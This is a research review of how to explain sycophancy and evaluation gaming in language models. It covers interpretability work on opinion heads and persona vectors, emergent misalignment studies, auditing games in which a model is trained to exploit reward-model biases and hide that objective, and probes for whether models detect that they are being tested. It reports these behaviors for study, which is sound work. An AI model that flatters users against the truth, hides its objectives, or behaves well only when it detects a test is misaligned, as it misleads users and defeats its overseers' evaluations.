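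By this rule, the opinion heads and preference tuning are compatible explanations. The heads explain how the user's remark changes the finished network's answer from the one it would give without the remark. Preference tuning explains why this network gives in more often than it would have after different training. The two explanations can also support each other. The heads had a larger effect in Llama's assistant version than in its pretrained version, as we would expect if later training worked partly by strengthening them.

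Preference tuning and earlier training are partly competing explanations of why the finished model gives in more often than a differently trained one. Both could have contributed, so they conflict only if somebody calls one of them the main source. Skipping preference tuning should remove most of the sycophancy if preference tuning is the main source, and change little if earlier training is. Yang and colleagues favor earlier training, and they infer that human preferences may be less to blame than developers' decisions about data. That inference is weaker than their finding about earlier training, because developers also decide where the preference data comes from.

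Confusion and intent compete as explanations of a single answer. Suppose a user confidently says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the model agrees. Either the model took his confidence as evidence, or it knew the capital was Canberra and wanted to please him. Both explain the answer, but they predict different behavior if the user says he would be glad to be corrected. Over many conversations, a mixture of the two may fit the model's behavior better than either alone.

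A single word, such as "only", can make compatible accounts contradict each other. "These heads carry the opinion" allows for other routes, but "only these heads carry the opinion" contradicts any account that cites one.

### Whether the heads leave a motive nothing to do

Some philosophers think a physical explanation can compete with a mental one even when the two seem to fit together. Jaegwon Kim developed the best-known argument for this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* illustrates it with Jennie, who eats a peach because she wants one. Her arm moves because nerve signals make her muscles contract, and those signals have physical causes of their own, so physical events are enough to produce the movement.

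Kim's exclusion principle says that an event can't have two sufficient causes at the same time. He makes an exception when two independent causes coincide, as when somebody drops a match in a house just as lightning strikes it. Jennie's desire depends on what her brain is doing, so the exception doesn't apply. Kim concludes that the desire either is the physical event or caused nothing.

The same argument applies to a model that supposedly agreed because it wanted approval. The activity of the opinion heads, together with the rest of the network, was enough to produce "Sydney". If wanting approval is something other than that activity, it seems to have contributed nothing to the output.

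Kim's principle covers only causes that occur at the same time, so it doesn't rule out explanations that cite training data or incentives. A rater's choice helped shape the attention heads, and months later those heads affected the answer, so both belong to the same causal chain.

The argument may also rule out too many causes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it may extend to biology, geology and economics, which cite causes that depend on physical ones. An attention head depends on electrical activity in a chip, so the same reasoning would imply that heads, like motives, cause nothing. Anyone who uses the argument to favor heads over motives has to explain why it doesn't also apply to heads.

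Kim had a similar principle for explanations, but it rules out only a second explanation that is both complete and independent. It could therefore allow a motive account that depends on what the network is doing. However, it is hard to see why he should allow dependent explanations while forbidding dependent causes.

Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, argues that the standard versions of the causal exclusion argument hold the wrong things fixed. In his view, a belief or desire is a cause if changing it would change the action. Someone who eats carrots because she thinks they are healthy would stop if she came to believe they were poisonous. We don't need to ask whether she would stop if her brain stayed exactly the same, because her belief can't change unless her brain does.

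Baumgartner objected that Woodward's conditions seem to require that impossible comparison, since an intervention on a belief must leave the action's other causes alone. He and Gebharter raised the same difficulty about the mimosa and its cells. Woodward replied that an intervention doesn't need to hold fixed factors that can't be held fixed. The dispute continues. In *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024) constructed what they consider the strongest interventionist version of the exclusion argument and proposed a way to overcome it.

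Woodward's approach is more useful because it lets an investigator test both claims. She can test "it wanted approval" by convincing the model that this user likes to be corrected, and "these heads fired" by patching the heads. If each change reduces agreement, both claims have support, and she should repeat the first experiment while recording the heads. If the new belief weakens the heads' output, the motive probably works through them. If agreement falls while their output stays the same, the belief must act elsewhere, perhaps on how later heads use the pointer to the user's answer. If the model adopts the new belief but agrees as often as before, that is good evidence against the motive, however active the heads were.

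On a related view, from Christian List and Peter Menzies, something is a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it. By this test, the cause is sometimes the motive rather than the heads. If an experimenter ablates the opinion heads, other heads take over, and the model still seeks approval by agreeing, then its agreement depended on the motive rather than those particular heads. In Llama, the heads did make a difference, because patching four of them removed most of the agreement.

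Williams and colleagues support using several descriptions of one network, which they call explanatory pluralism. This approach lets us combine an explanation in terms of attention heads with one in terms of motives, but it doesn't justify keeping both confusion and intent as explanations of the same answer.

### Why the causes have no fixed shares

When two causes combine, there is often no single answer to how much each contributed. As an example with invented rates, suppose a developer trains four copies of a model and measures how often each agrees with mistaken users.

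| Fine-tuning data | Reward neutral | Reward favors agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Without agreeing replies | 10% | 23% |
| With agreeing replies | 30% | 54% |

Together, the data and the reward raise the rate by 44 points. The data adds 20 points if we count it first and 31 if we count it after the reward. Its share of the increase is therefore 45 or 70 percent, and the table gives no reason to prefer either figure.

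The order of training doesn't settle how much the data contributed. Without the agreeing replies, the finished model would have agreed 23 percent of the time instead of 54, so they made a difference of 31 points to the model people used. The checkpoints would show a rise of only 20 points during fine-tuning, which comes first, because the rate would go from 10 to 30 percent before later reaching 54.

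Relative to the finished model, removing the data lowers the rate by 31 points and removing the reward lowers it by 24. These add up to 55 points, more than the 44 to be explained. Both figures are still correct, and probably the ones the developer needs, because each measures the effect of one repair.

The biologist Richard Lewontin made the same point about genes and environments in 1974. If two people build a wall, we can count how many bricks each of them laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't sensibly say how much of the wall is due to each. Agreeing replies and a reward for agreement are more like the mortar and bricks, since reward can amplify only answers the model sometimes gives.

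The two effects do add up on the log-odds scale, where a rate p becomes ln[p / (1 − p)]. Rates of 10, 30, 23 and 54 percent become −2.20, −0.85, −1.21 and 0.16. The data adds about 1.4 and the reward about 1.0, whichever comes first. The rates were chosen to fit the reward formula, in which a fixed advantage multiplies the odds of agreeing by a fixed amount.

On the log-odds scale, the data's share is a little under 60 percent, but that isn't the true share either. A developer who wants to know how many users her model misleads should count percentage points. The share would also change if she had used twice as many agreeing replies, because it depends on the sizes of the two changes being compared. The log-odds do show that neither cause changes the strength of the other's effect, and that the data adds more percentage points after the reward only because the rate starts closer to 50 percent.

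### Studies that follow training into the network

Research on persona vectors connects training data, the network's internals and behavior. A persona vector is a direction in activation space for a character trait. To extract one, researchers prompt a model to show the trait and then its opposite, keep the replies that a judge model rates as clear examples, and take the difference in average activations between the two sets (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*). Vennemeyer and colleagues took the same kind of difference for agreement and praise.

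Anthropic reported in 2025 that when training data points further along one of these vectors, the fine-tuned model tends to shift further along it, and that this shift correlates with a change in the trait. This suggests that the data shifts the model along the vector, and that this shift changes its behavior. Testing this requires intervening on the data, intervening on the vector, and showing that the data affects behavior through the vector.

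In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) did the first two on three open models, for sycophancy and hallucination (making things up). Fine-tuning on examples of a trait raised its score from 4–34 percent to 89–100 percent. Subtracting the vector from the original models while they ran lowered the score to below 6 percent.

Their main experiment comes closer to testing the whole chain. They added the vector to the model's activations during fine-tuning and removed it afterwards. Because the vector already pushes the model towards the trait during training, the weights don't have to change as much to produce it. If the data worked entirely through this direction, the finished model should barely show the trait.

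At the highest strength tested, the sycophancy score was still 28 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, 60 percent in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 76 percent in a 14-billion-parameter one. The direction therefore seems to account for much of the data's effect in Llama and less in the Qwen models. The rest of the effect may work through other mechanisms, although a badly chosen layer could produce the same result. Each figure also comes from a single training run.

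The hallucination vector had a large side effect. In the smaller Qwen model, steering with it during fine-tuning cut the success rate of attempts to obtain harmful answers from 72 to 4 percent, while hallucination fell only to 77 percent. The vector evidently affects much more than hallucination, so steering with it is a poor test of how a single trait arises. The sycophancy vector had smaller side effects.

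Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for the origin of such directions in OLMo 3. They extracted usable vectors after 0.22 percent of pretraining. These vectors still steered the finished assistant, although the earliest were only loosely similar to the final ones. Later training seems to strengthen or weaken directions that already exist. The researchers did not vary the pretraining text, so their results show when the directions appeared but not which text produced them.

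Emergent misalignment is a different failure, in which training on a narrow kind of bad answer makes a model malicious in unrelated conversations. A version of GPT-4o trained on incorrect advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on correct or incorrect answers in several subjects. Only the copies trained on incorrect answers became malicious, so the evidence linking the data to the behavior comes from an intervention.

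They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Of its 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on bad answers, and steered the model with each. The most effective one is active on toxic speech from morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions less so. The subtraction is better evidence because it reduced a failure that training had already produced.

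These experiments tested whether bad data activates the feature and whether the feature affects behavior, but they don't show how much of the data's effect passes through the feature. The feature plausibly comes from characters in the pretraining text, but the researchers did not test this by changing that text. When only 5 percent of the training answers were bad, the feature became more active but the model showed no misalignment in the main test, so some extra activity isn't enough to produce the failure.

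The OpenAI team also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with graders that rewarded either accurate or inaccurate answers. Rewarding inaccurate answers produced misalignment. The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training, whereas safety training had made little difference when the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on prewritten answers. They suspect that the starting model matters more when a model is trained on answers it produces itself. If so, any account of a reward's effect must also specify the starting model.

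Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the steering on four open models. Adding one feature made Gemma 3 27B give malicious answers 62 percent of the time, compared with at most 35 percent after fine-tuning on bad advice. Only a fifth of the features they selected could induce misalignment, and the ones that had shifted most during training were not the most effective. A shift in a feature is therefore a reason to test it, but until the feature is tested, the shift is only weak evidence that it contributes to the failure.

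They also searched a million web documents for text that activated the effective features, and found passages featuring villains, domination and mockery. Fine-tuning on the top documents increased the activity of 21 of the 23 features tested. But when they trained for misalignment on this kind of human-written text, the models became incoherent more often than malicious. Questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material worked better, producing malicious answers up to 10 percent of the time in Gemma 3 27B. Similar pairs based on random documents produced them 4 percent of the time. Both the content and the form of the data mattered, so an explanation based on training data would miss part of the cause if it cited only the topic of the examples.

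### The experiment that would separate data from reward

A developer could separate the two causes of sycophancy by training models with every combination of them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Rewriting or Reweighting?* when they trained Llama-3.1-8B towards or away from sycophancy by imitation, by preference tuning, or by one followed by the other. Imitation alone left the model with a sycophancy score of 0.65 or 0.33, depending on the direction of training, while preference tuning alone left it at 0.47 or 0.44.

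They also found that imitation moved the internal directions associated with sycophancy further than preference tuning did. They conclude that imitation tends to rewrite a model's representations, while preference tuning mostly changes how the model uses them. But their preference tuning barely changed the model's sycophancy, so its small effect on those directions is unsurprising. And when they used both methods together, both always pushed the same way. They did not test the informative combinations, in which the data favors agreement and the preferences oppose it, or the reverse.

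For a full test, the developer would start with copies of one pretrained model. She would fine-tune half on replies that agree with mistaken users and half on equally polite replies that correct them. She would then divide each half again for preference tuning. Every copy would see the same pairs of answers, but the choices would favor agreement in one group and be unrelated to it in the other. Because training results vary by chance, she would need several copies for each combination.

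If L stands for the log-odds of agreeing, the quantity

interaction = (L with both − L with data only) − (L with reward only − L with neither)

measures whether one cause changes the effect of the other. It is close to zero for the invented rates above. A positive value would mean that each cause makes the other more effective, and a negative one that their effects overlap.

| Neither | Data only | Reward only | Both | What the developer should conclude |
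|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54% | 10% | 54% | The data caused the increase, and changing the reward would not help. |
| 10% | 10% | 54% | 54% | The reward caused it, and changing the fine-tuning data would not help. |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 54% | Both were necessary, so removing either is enough. |
| 10% | 54% | 54% | 54% | Either was enough, so she has to remove both. |
| 10% | 30% | 23% | 54% | Both contributed independently, and removing one helps partly. |
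| 54% | 54% | 54% | 54% | Neither made a difference, so she should look elsewhere, starting with pretraining. |

The fourth pattern is the easiest to misread. A developer who removed only the data or only the reward would see no improvement, and might wrongly conclude that the cause she had removed was harmless. An experimenter might make the same mistake after ablating an attention head that has a backup.

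The answer will probably depend on the kind of sycophancy. When Blank and colleagues reversed OLMo 3's preferences, the model almost stopped giving in to objections like "Are you sure?", but it still usually gave in when the objection named a wrong answer. The developer should measure the two behaviors separately, since one might fit the second row of the table and the other the last row.

She could also patch the opinion heads in every copy. If the reward made agreement more common and patching the heads removed the increase, the reward probably worked by strengthening those heads or later parts' response to them. If the increase remained after patching, she would have to look for other parts of the network that the reward had changed.

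## Judging how complete an explanation is

An investigator could keep adding to an explanation of the Sydney answer almost forever. After describing the attention heads, she could describe their weights, and then the arithmetic on each chip. She could also examine the hundreds of thousands of preference pairs used in training. At some point she has to decide that she has explained enough, and researchers disagree about when that is.

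### What counts as enough

Craver denies that more detail always makes an explanation better and accepts that an ideally complete explanation would often be unwieldy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*. Critics sometimes attribute the view he denies to philosophers of mechanism. In *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, Siegel and Craver (2023) require only that a constitutive explanation reveal something about the mechanism instead of describing the phenomenon again. Saying that a pill makes people sleepy because it has a "dormitive virtue" fails this requirement, as does saying that a model agreed with a user because it is sycophantic.

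The same statement can explain one thing and not another. In Siegel and Craver's example, Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, helps explain why the balloon popped. It can't explain why gases expand when heated, because the law is a description of that behavior. Similarly, a formula that predicted a model's agreement from how confident a user sounds could help explain why the model agreed with a particular user, but not why confidence has that effect.

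Craver and David Kaplan proposed in 2020 that an explanation is complete if it includes everything relevant to a chosen contrast. Krickel, de Bruin and Douw (2023), in *How and when are topological explanations complete mechanistic explanations?*, describe a procedure for finding what is relevant. To explain why a nerve cell's voltage peaks at 30 millivolts rather than higher, an investigator would:

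1. identify the mechanism that produces the actual peak;
2. identify the mechanisms that would produce a higher one;
3. find the mechanism in step 2 that is most similar to the actual one;
4. list the differences between those two that hold for every mechanism in step 2.

Suppose we ask why Llama answered hydrogen rather than helium. It could have answered helium because the user gave no opinion, because the opinion heads didn't respond, or because later heads didn't use what the opinion heads wrote. In each case, the pointer to the user's answer would not have controlled what the later heads retrieved. So the complete explanation is that the pointer did control it. This explanation doesn't need to list the heads that wrote the pointer, though we would need the list to explain why patching those four heads changed the answer.

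Krickel and colleagues call the procedure an ideal and admit that real research is messier. Nobody can list every way Llama might have produced the answer "helium". This gives some support to Franklin-Hall's view, in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* (2016), that the mechanists' standards are promissory notes.

Other philosophers defend leaving out the parts altogether. Levy and Bechtel (2013) argue in *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms* that the pattern of causal connections can sometimes explain how a mechanism behaves, whatever its parts are. Their example comes from research on network motifs, small wiring patterns that recur in living cells. In one motif, A switches on B, and C needs both A and B. A short burst of A ends before enough B has built up, so C stays off, whichever molecules play the three roles.

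By this standard, it may be enough to say that early heads mark an answer and later heads retrieve whichever answer is marked. That pattern fits Llama, Mistral and Gemma, although the heads and layers differ between models. Boone and Piccinini (2016) argue in *Mechanistic Abstraction* that even an ideally complete explanation typically leaves out many details.

The two positions are compatible. Krickel and colleagues consider why some patients with Alzheimer's disease have cognitive deficits and others don't. The proposed answer is that the affected patients have more damage in the brain regions with the most connections. Adding every connection in every patient's brain would not improve it, because those details differ even among patients with the same deficits. (The evidence for this answer is so far a correlation.)

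Pragmatists, such as the Google DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda, care mainly about whether an explanation lets people predict and repair a model's behavior. They can stop investigating sooner than Craver and Kaplan would if a partial explanation already does this.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, offer ways to compare explanations but don't say when one is complete. They list qualities that they think make an explanation more likely to be true, and consider three especially useful for choosing between rival explanations. The three include simplicity and fruitfulness, which is the probability that the explanation gives to data nobody had when it was proposed. They treat practical usefulness as one kind of fruitfulness, so for them the pragmatists' test is only one of many.

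The third quality is being hard to vary. An explanation E has this quality if no small change to it would increase

log P(data | E) − complexity of E.

The explanation "the model wanted to please the user" is easy to vary if its defenders answer each failed prediction by saying that something else would have pleased that user.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value co-explanation, which means accounting for several findings together. For two findings it is

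log [P(both | E) / (P(first | E) × P(second | E))].

Suppose an explanation assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two findings: that a chatbot adopts a user's stated answer, and that its pretrained version adopts an answer stated in plain text. If it assigns a probability of 0.4 to both together, its co-explanation is ln(0.4/0.25), or about 0.47. If the findings were independent under the explanation, their joint probability would be 0.25 and the co-explanation would be zero.

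### One explanation, several verdicts

The pointer explanation of Llama's sycophancy is more complete by some of these standards than by others. By Craver and Kaplan's standard, it is nearly complete for the contrast between hydrogen and helium. The main gap is that nobody knows what the later heads compute when they use the pointer, so "pointer" is still partly a filler term. Levy and Bechtel could accept this gap if the overall pattern is enough to account for the behavior. For the contrast between this Llama and a differently trained one, the explanation is far from complete by Craver and Kaplan's standard, because it doesn't cover training.

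A pragmatist who only wants Llama to resist wrong answers that users name might stop investigating here, since ablating a few heads removes most of the model's agreement with those answers. If she also needed the model to accept correct hints, she would have to investigate further, because Chen and colleagues' accuracy checks didn't cover such hints.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi would compare the explanation with its rivals. The explanation is more fruitful than the claim that the user's opinion overrides the model's knowledge, because largely the same heads appeared when users described an answer without naming it. But it doesn't unify sycophancy very well, because partly different heads respond to "Are you sure?".

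I think Craver and Kaplan's standard should decide what an explanation has to include, and prediction and repair should count as evidence that the explanation is correct. A repair can work for the wrong reason, for example by making a model ignore everything users believe. Evaluation gaming makes the pragmatic standard even riskier, because the model may behave well in the tests the developer uses to check the repair.

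### Three scores for a circuit

An investigator who has listed the relevant parts also needs evidence that none are missing. Baetu (2015), in *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations*, suggests using a mathematical simulation to check whether the known parts are enough to produce the phenomenon. With a neural network, an experimenter can run a similar check on the real system by neutralizing everything outside the proposed circuit.

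Let M be the whole network, C the proposed circuit, and F a measure of behavior, such as how often the model agrees with a wrong user. Write C∖K for the circuit with a set of parts K removed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe three criteria that researchers use:

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit behaves like the network, so |F(C) − F(M)| is small.
- **Completeness:** the two still behave alike after the same damage, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K of the circuit's parts.
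- **Minimality:** every part v matters in some situation, so there is some K for which removing v from C∖K changes F a lot.

"Complete" is narrower here than in Craver and Kaplan's sense, because it concerns only whether the circuit leaves out parts of the network.

Suppose a network agrees with mistaken users 90 percent of the time. Heads A and B each carry the user's opinion, and either is enough by itself. Part R retrieves the answer, and part Z does nothing relevant. Removing R, or removing A and B together, reduces agreement to zero.

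| Proposed circuit | Faithful? | Complete? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and R | Yes (90%) | No | Yes |
| A, B and R | Yes (90%) | Yes | Yes |
| A, B, R and Z | Yes (90%) | Yes | No, Z never matters |
| A and B | No (0%) | No | No, neither matters without R |

The first circuit reproduces the behavior perfectly but omits the backup, B. Removing A from the circuit reduces its agreement to zero, but when A is removed from the whole network, the network still agrees 90 percent of the time because B takes over. A developer who trusted the faithfulness score would ablate A and see no improvement. The second circuit passes the minimality test even though A and B are redundant, because each becomes essential once the other is removed.

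In practice the criteria conflict, and sometimes no circuit satisfies all three. Completeness favors including even parts with small effects, while minimality favors leaving them out. Testing completeness fully is also impractical, because a circuit of only 20 parts has more than a million possible sets K. Search programs therefore find circuits that satisfy the criteria approximately. When one circuit scores well, others may too, as Méloux and colleagues found in their tiny networks.

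Llama's opinion heads do fairly well by these criteria, but the testing is unfinished. Patching the four strongest heads did not remove all of the agreement, so a circuit with only those heads is incomplete. Chen and colleagues' patches did not measure faithfulness, which would require leaving these heads active while neutralizing everything else that might carry the opinion.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs more promising. This method uses an explanation of a network to prove a minimum for its accuracy. A better explanation allows a higher minimum, a shorter computation, or both. Researchers don't yet know how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger models.

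### Whether a method has earned trust

An explanation may also depend on a tool that nobody has checked on real behavior. Karvonen and colleagues provide such a check with CHIVE, their system for testing explanations with prompt edits. They gave an AI agent a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change a particular behavior. They had already run the edit, so they knew the answer. The claim that an edit would change the behavior counted as true if the edit had changed the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it had changed it by at most 15.

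Some agents could also use a tool that reads the model's activations. Sparse autoencoders list the active features, natural-language autoencoders describe an activation in words, and activation oracles answer questions about it. None of the three helped. The researchers scored each agent by the chance that it ranked a random true claim above a random false one. In various settings with Gemma 3 27B, the tools changed this score by −0.012 to +0.004, and no change was distinguishable from zero. Other agents got similar results, and automatically tuning the tools' prompts and settings overnight didn't help.

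The agents did use the tools' outputs. For the coding error caused by misleading parameter names, a natural-language autoencoder's output described the model as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped the agent identify the cause. But other outputs missed the cause or gave a wrong one. The outputs usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behavior, but rarely described one as causing the other. For edits that changed the behavior, the natural-language autoencoder's output included an explicit causal link in only 0.6 percent of cases.

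Karvonen and colleagues also question how much such tools help people think of explanations. They took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause, and described only the behavior to two older Claude models. In one of these cases, a model had answered an English prompt in Russian because its fine-tuning data paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. For each behavior, both models named the cause within their first three guesses at least 60 percent of the time.

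Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons not to dismiss the tools. The behaviors were mostly simple, such as coding errors and odd choices in stories, and a model that writes code to fool a grader may have clearer internal representations of what it is doing. Developers use these tools where no clean edit is available, for example to look for unspoken evaluation awareness. The experiment also excluded patching and steering, because an agent that could intervene would nearly be running the experiment it was supposed to predict.

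The result still matters for claims about what a model believed. Learning that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy" should reassure a developer only if the model would not have bypassed the permissions without that belief. That is a causal claim, and Karvonen and colleagues regard such claims as only suggestive when they rest on these tools alone.

In a more encouraging experiment from 2025, Anthropic trained a model to exploit biases in reward models and hide that it was doing so, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders, behavioral tests and searches of the training data. This shows that investigators can find a hidden fault, but not how much the sparse autoencoders contributed by themselves.

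Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, such as scoring responses higher when they recommend films, and then rewarded it for exploiting most of these biases. It also learned to exploit biases left out of the rewarded training. After they trained it further to conceal its objective, it almost never revealed that objective under automated questioning.

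A sparse autoencoder found a feature that was active both when the model exploited a bias and when it read the invented documents. The feature also responded to chemistry terms, and Sheshadri and colleagues don't know whether it would have led a team to the hidden objective.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted faults are easier to find because they stand out inside the network. If researchers train a model to keep a secret word, for example, that word may be active in the network even though it appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of a natural behavior, by contrast, is usually already visible in the prompt. In the Sydney case, the investigator would learn nothing new from a tool that reported "the user thinks it is Sydney".

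But a planted fault can be hard to explain too. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. In one scenario, a rule might depend on low oversight, disabled logging and a high risk score, and ignore seven other facts in the prompt. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation, and some had no training in explaining it. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of an interpretability tool, and had to predict others.

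| What the agent had besides ten decisions | No explanation training | Truthful explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the model told the truth, asking it worked best. Otherwise, only gradient-based methods, which estimate how much the answer would change if part of the input changed, reliably helped, and relevance patching was the best of them. Whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule accounted for about 56 percent of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but at most about 2 percent for the sparse autoencoder and logit lens methods. Their scores mostly reflected which facts were in the prompt or other things unrelated to the rule.

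The gains were modest. A simple program that assumed the rule was a decision tree scored 77.1 percent on the models with no explanation training, without looking inside them. Every method scored only about 57 to 61 percent on the most complicated rules.

Together, these studies suggest trusting tools that measure effects more than tools that describe what a network contains. An investigator can check any tool by using it to predict the results of new edits before running them, and comparing those predictions with the predictions of someone who has only read the transcript.

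### A checklist, applied to sycophancy

The checklist below combines these requirements. The grades are for current explanations of sycophantic agreement, including giving in when a user objects.

| Item | Question | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Phenomenon | What exactly does the model do, how often, and compared with what? | Good |
| Trigger | What in the prompt sets it off? | Good |
| Parts | Which parts of the network produce it? | Fair |
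| Organization | How do those parts work together, step by step? | Poor |
| Origin in data | Which examples or training stages taught it? | Poor |
| Role of reward | Would different rewards have prevented it? | Fair |
| Predictions that held | What did the explanation correctly predict in new cases? | Fair |
| Rivals excluded | Which other explanations did a test rule out? | Poor |

The items an explanation needs depend on the question. An explanation of why a model failed with this prompt rather than a neutral one can leave out the training data and the reward, but an explanation of why it fails more than a differently trained model has to include them.

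**Phenomenon and trigger.** Researchers have separated a model's agreement with users from its praise of them. They have also distinguished cases where the user suggests a wrong answer from cases where the user only objects, for example by asking "Are you sure?", and have varied these two triggers directly. They know less about why a model gives in on some questions but not others, although Yao and colleagues have made a good start by comparing how strongly the user's remark pushes the model with how large a lead the original answer had.

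**Parts and organization.** A few attention heads account for most of Llama's agreement with named wrong answers, but in other models this agreement depends on more components. Nobody has yet activated the heads artificially or worked out the computation that uses the pointer.

**Data and reward.** Pretrained models already defer to stated answers, but nobody has changed the pretraining text and retrained a model to show which text teaches this. The evidence about preferences is much better. Blank and colleagues reversed the preferences and retrained OLMo 3, which helped, but much less when users named a wrong answer.

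**Predictions.** Most of the attention heads that Chen and colleagues found with multiple-choice questions also turned up with other kinds of prompt. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, how often the two teachers gave in predicted well how sycophantic the retrained models became. But nobody has shown that people can predict a model's answers better by knowing about the heads than by reading the transcript.

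Several studies used only questions that the model answered correctly on its own, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation. They don't settle the most important question about motive, which is whether the model treats the user's confidence as evidence or agrees in order to please them.

The grades would be lower for an explanation of any single model, because the best evidence about parts comes from Llama and the best evidence about reward comes from OLMo 3. Repeating the patching experiments on OLMo 3 would help most, because its developers have published its training data and checkpoints, and Blank and colleagues have already shown how to change its preferences.

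## How far evaluation gaming has been explained

Explaining evaluation gaming takes more steps than explaining the Sydney answer. Suppose a model leaves an answer key alone because the folder containing it looks artificial. The folder has to produce an internal state that represents a test, and that state has to change what the model does. The model may also write that this looks like a test, which may itself affect its behavior. A full explanation would cover these links and how training produced each one.

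Graded by the same checklist, current explanations of evaluation gaming do worse than those of sycophancy.

| Item | Sycophantic agreement | Evaluation gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Phenomenon | Good | Fair |
| Trigger | Good | Fair |
| Parts | Fair | Poor |
| Organization | Poor | Poor |
| Origin in data | Poor | Poor |
| Role of reward | Fair | Poor |
| Predictions that held | Fair | Poor |
| Rivals excluded | Poor | Poor |

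The first grade is only "fair" because evaluation gaming is a difference between how a model behaves in tests and how it behaves in ordinary use, and researchers often don't measure that difference. Instead, they measure how aware the model is of being tested, or how often it misbehaves in a test.

### Which cues a model notices

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a test environment that simulates a coding agent's work inside an AI company. According to AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, Claude models considered that they might be in a test much less often there than in an earlier environment. When the tasks were based on AISI staff's real coding work, the models could not reliably distinguish the results from records of real use. When the tasks were alignment tests, the models could still tell the difference, at least when asked. So some of the cues that reveal a test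 come from the environment and others from the task itself.

Changing the environment intervenes on the first link. But the researchers judged the effect by the models' statements, so the experiment doesn't show which internal state the cues produced.

### Whether the network represents a test

Most researchers look for that state with probes. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025). Their preferred probe ranked a random test prompt above a random ordinary one 81.6 percent of the time, compared with 51.7 percent for a random direction and 58.4 percent for prompt length. It also classified more than 80 percent of the prompts as test-like in three of four sets of deception tests.

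A probe like this may only have learned how tests are usually laid out. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained one on Llama-3.1-8B to separate exam questions from ordinary user requests. Another model then rewrote some of the requests as multiple-choice questions and structured problems, and the probe classified 94.5 percent of the rewritten requests as evaluations. It identified none of the test items written as conversation.

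Devbunova trained a second probe on examples in which format and context varied independently. Its error on rewritten requests fell to 7.2 percent, and it recognized all the conversational test items, so the network seems to carry some information beyond format. But the ordinary requests in both formats all came from one collection of chats, so the probe may have learned the topics common in that collection.

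Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, avoided part of this problem. They studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion weights, and built their probes from 16 pairs of prompts that differ only in framing, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At each layer they computed

v = mean(activation for the ordinary prompt − activation for the evaluation prompt),

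and scored new prompts by how far their activations pointed along v. They then checked whether the score separated questions from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, from real ChatGPT conversations. At the best layer it ranked a random pair correctly more than 70 percent of the time in every model, while random directions stayed near 50 percent.

Other layers are harder to explain. At several, especially in the OLMo 3 models, the figure fell below 50 percent, so the benchmark questions looked more like ordinary use than the real conversations did. In Nemotron, the largest model, the figure was about 30 percent in the middle and late layers when scores were averaged over the whole prompt. Heidari and colleagues found that which side of the direction counted as "evaluation" in those layers depended on the benchmark. A direction that represented only whether a prompt is a test shouldn't reverse between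 benchmarks.

Measures of evaluation awareness can also disagree about the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 compares probes with the model's own ratings of how realistic a transcript was. The probes could not tell real coding sessions from test scenarios built from them, but the ratings did better. The ratings failed on invented scenarios that ran in a real coding environment. Anthropic warns that probes "may encode spurious concepts", and that asking a model for a rating lets it reason in ways it may not have during the task.

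All these probe results are correlational, so they don't show whether the model uses the information.

### From the internal state to the words

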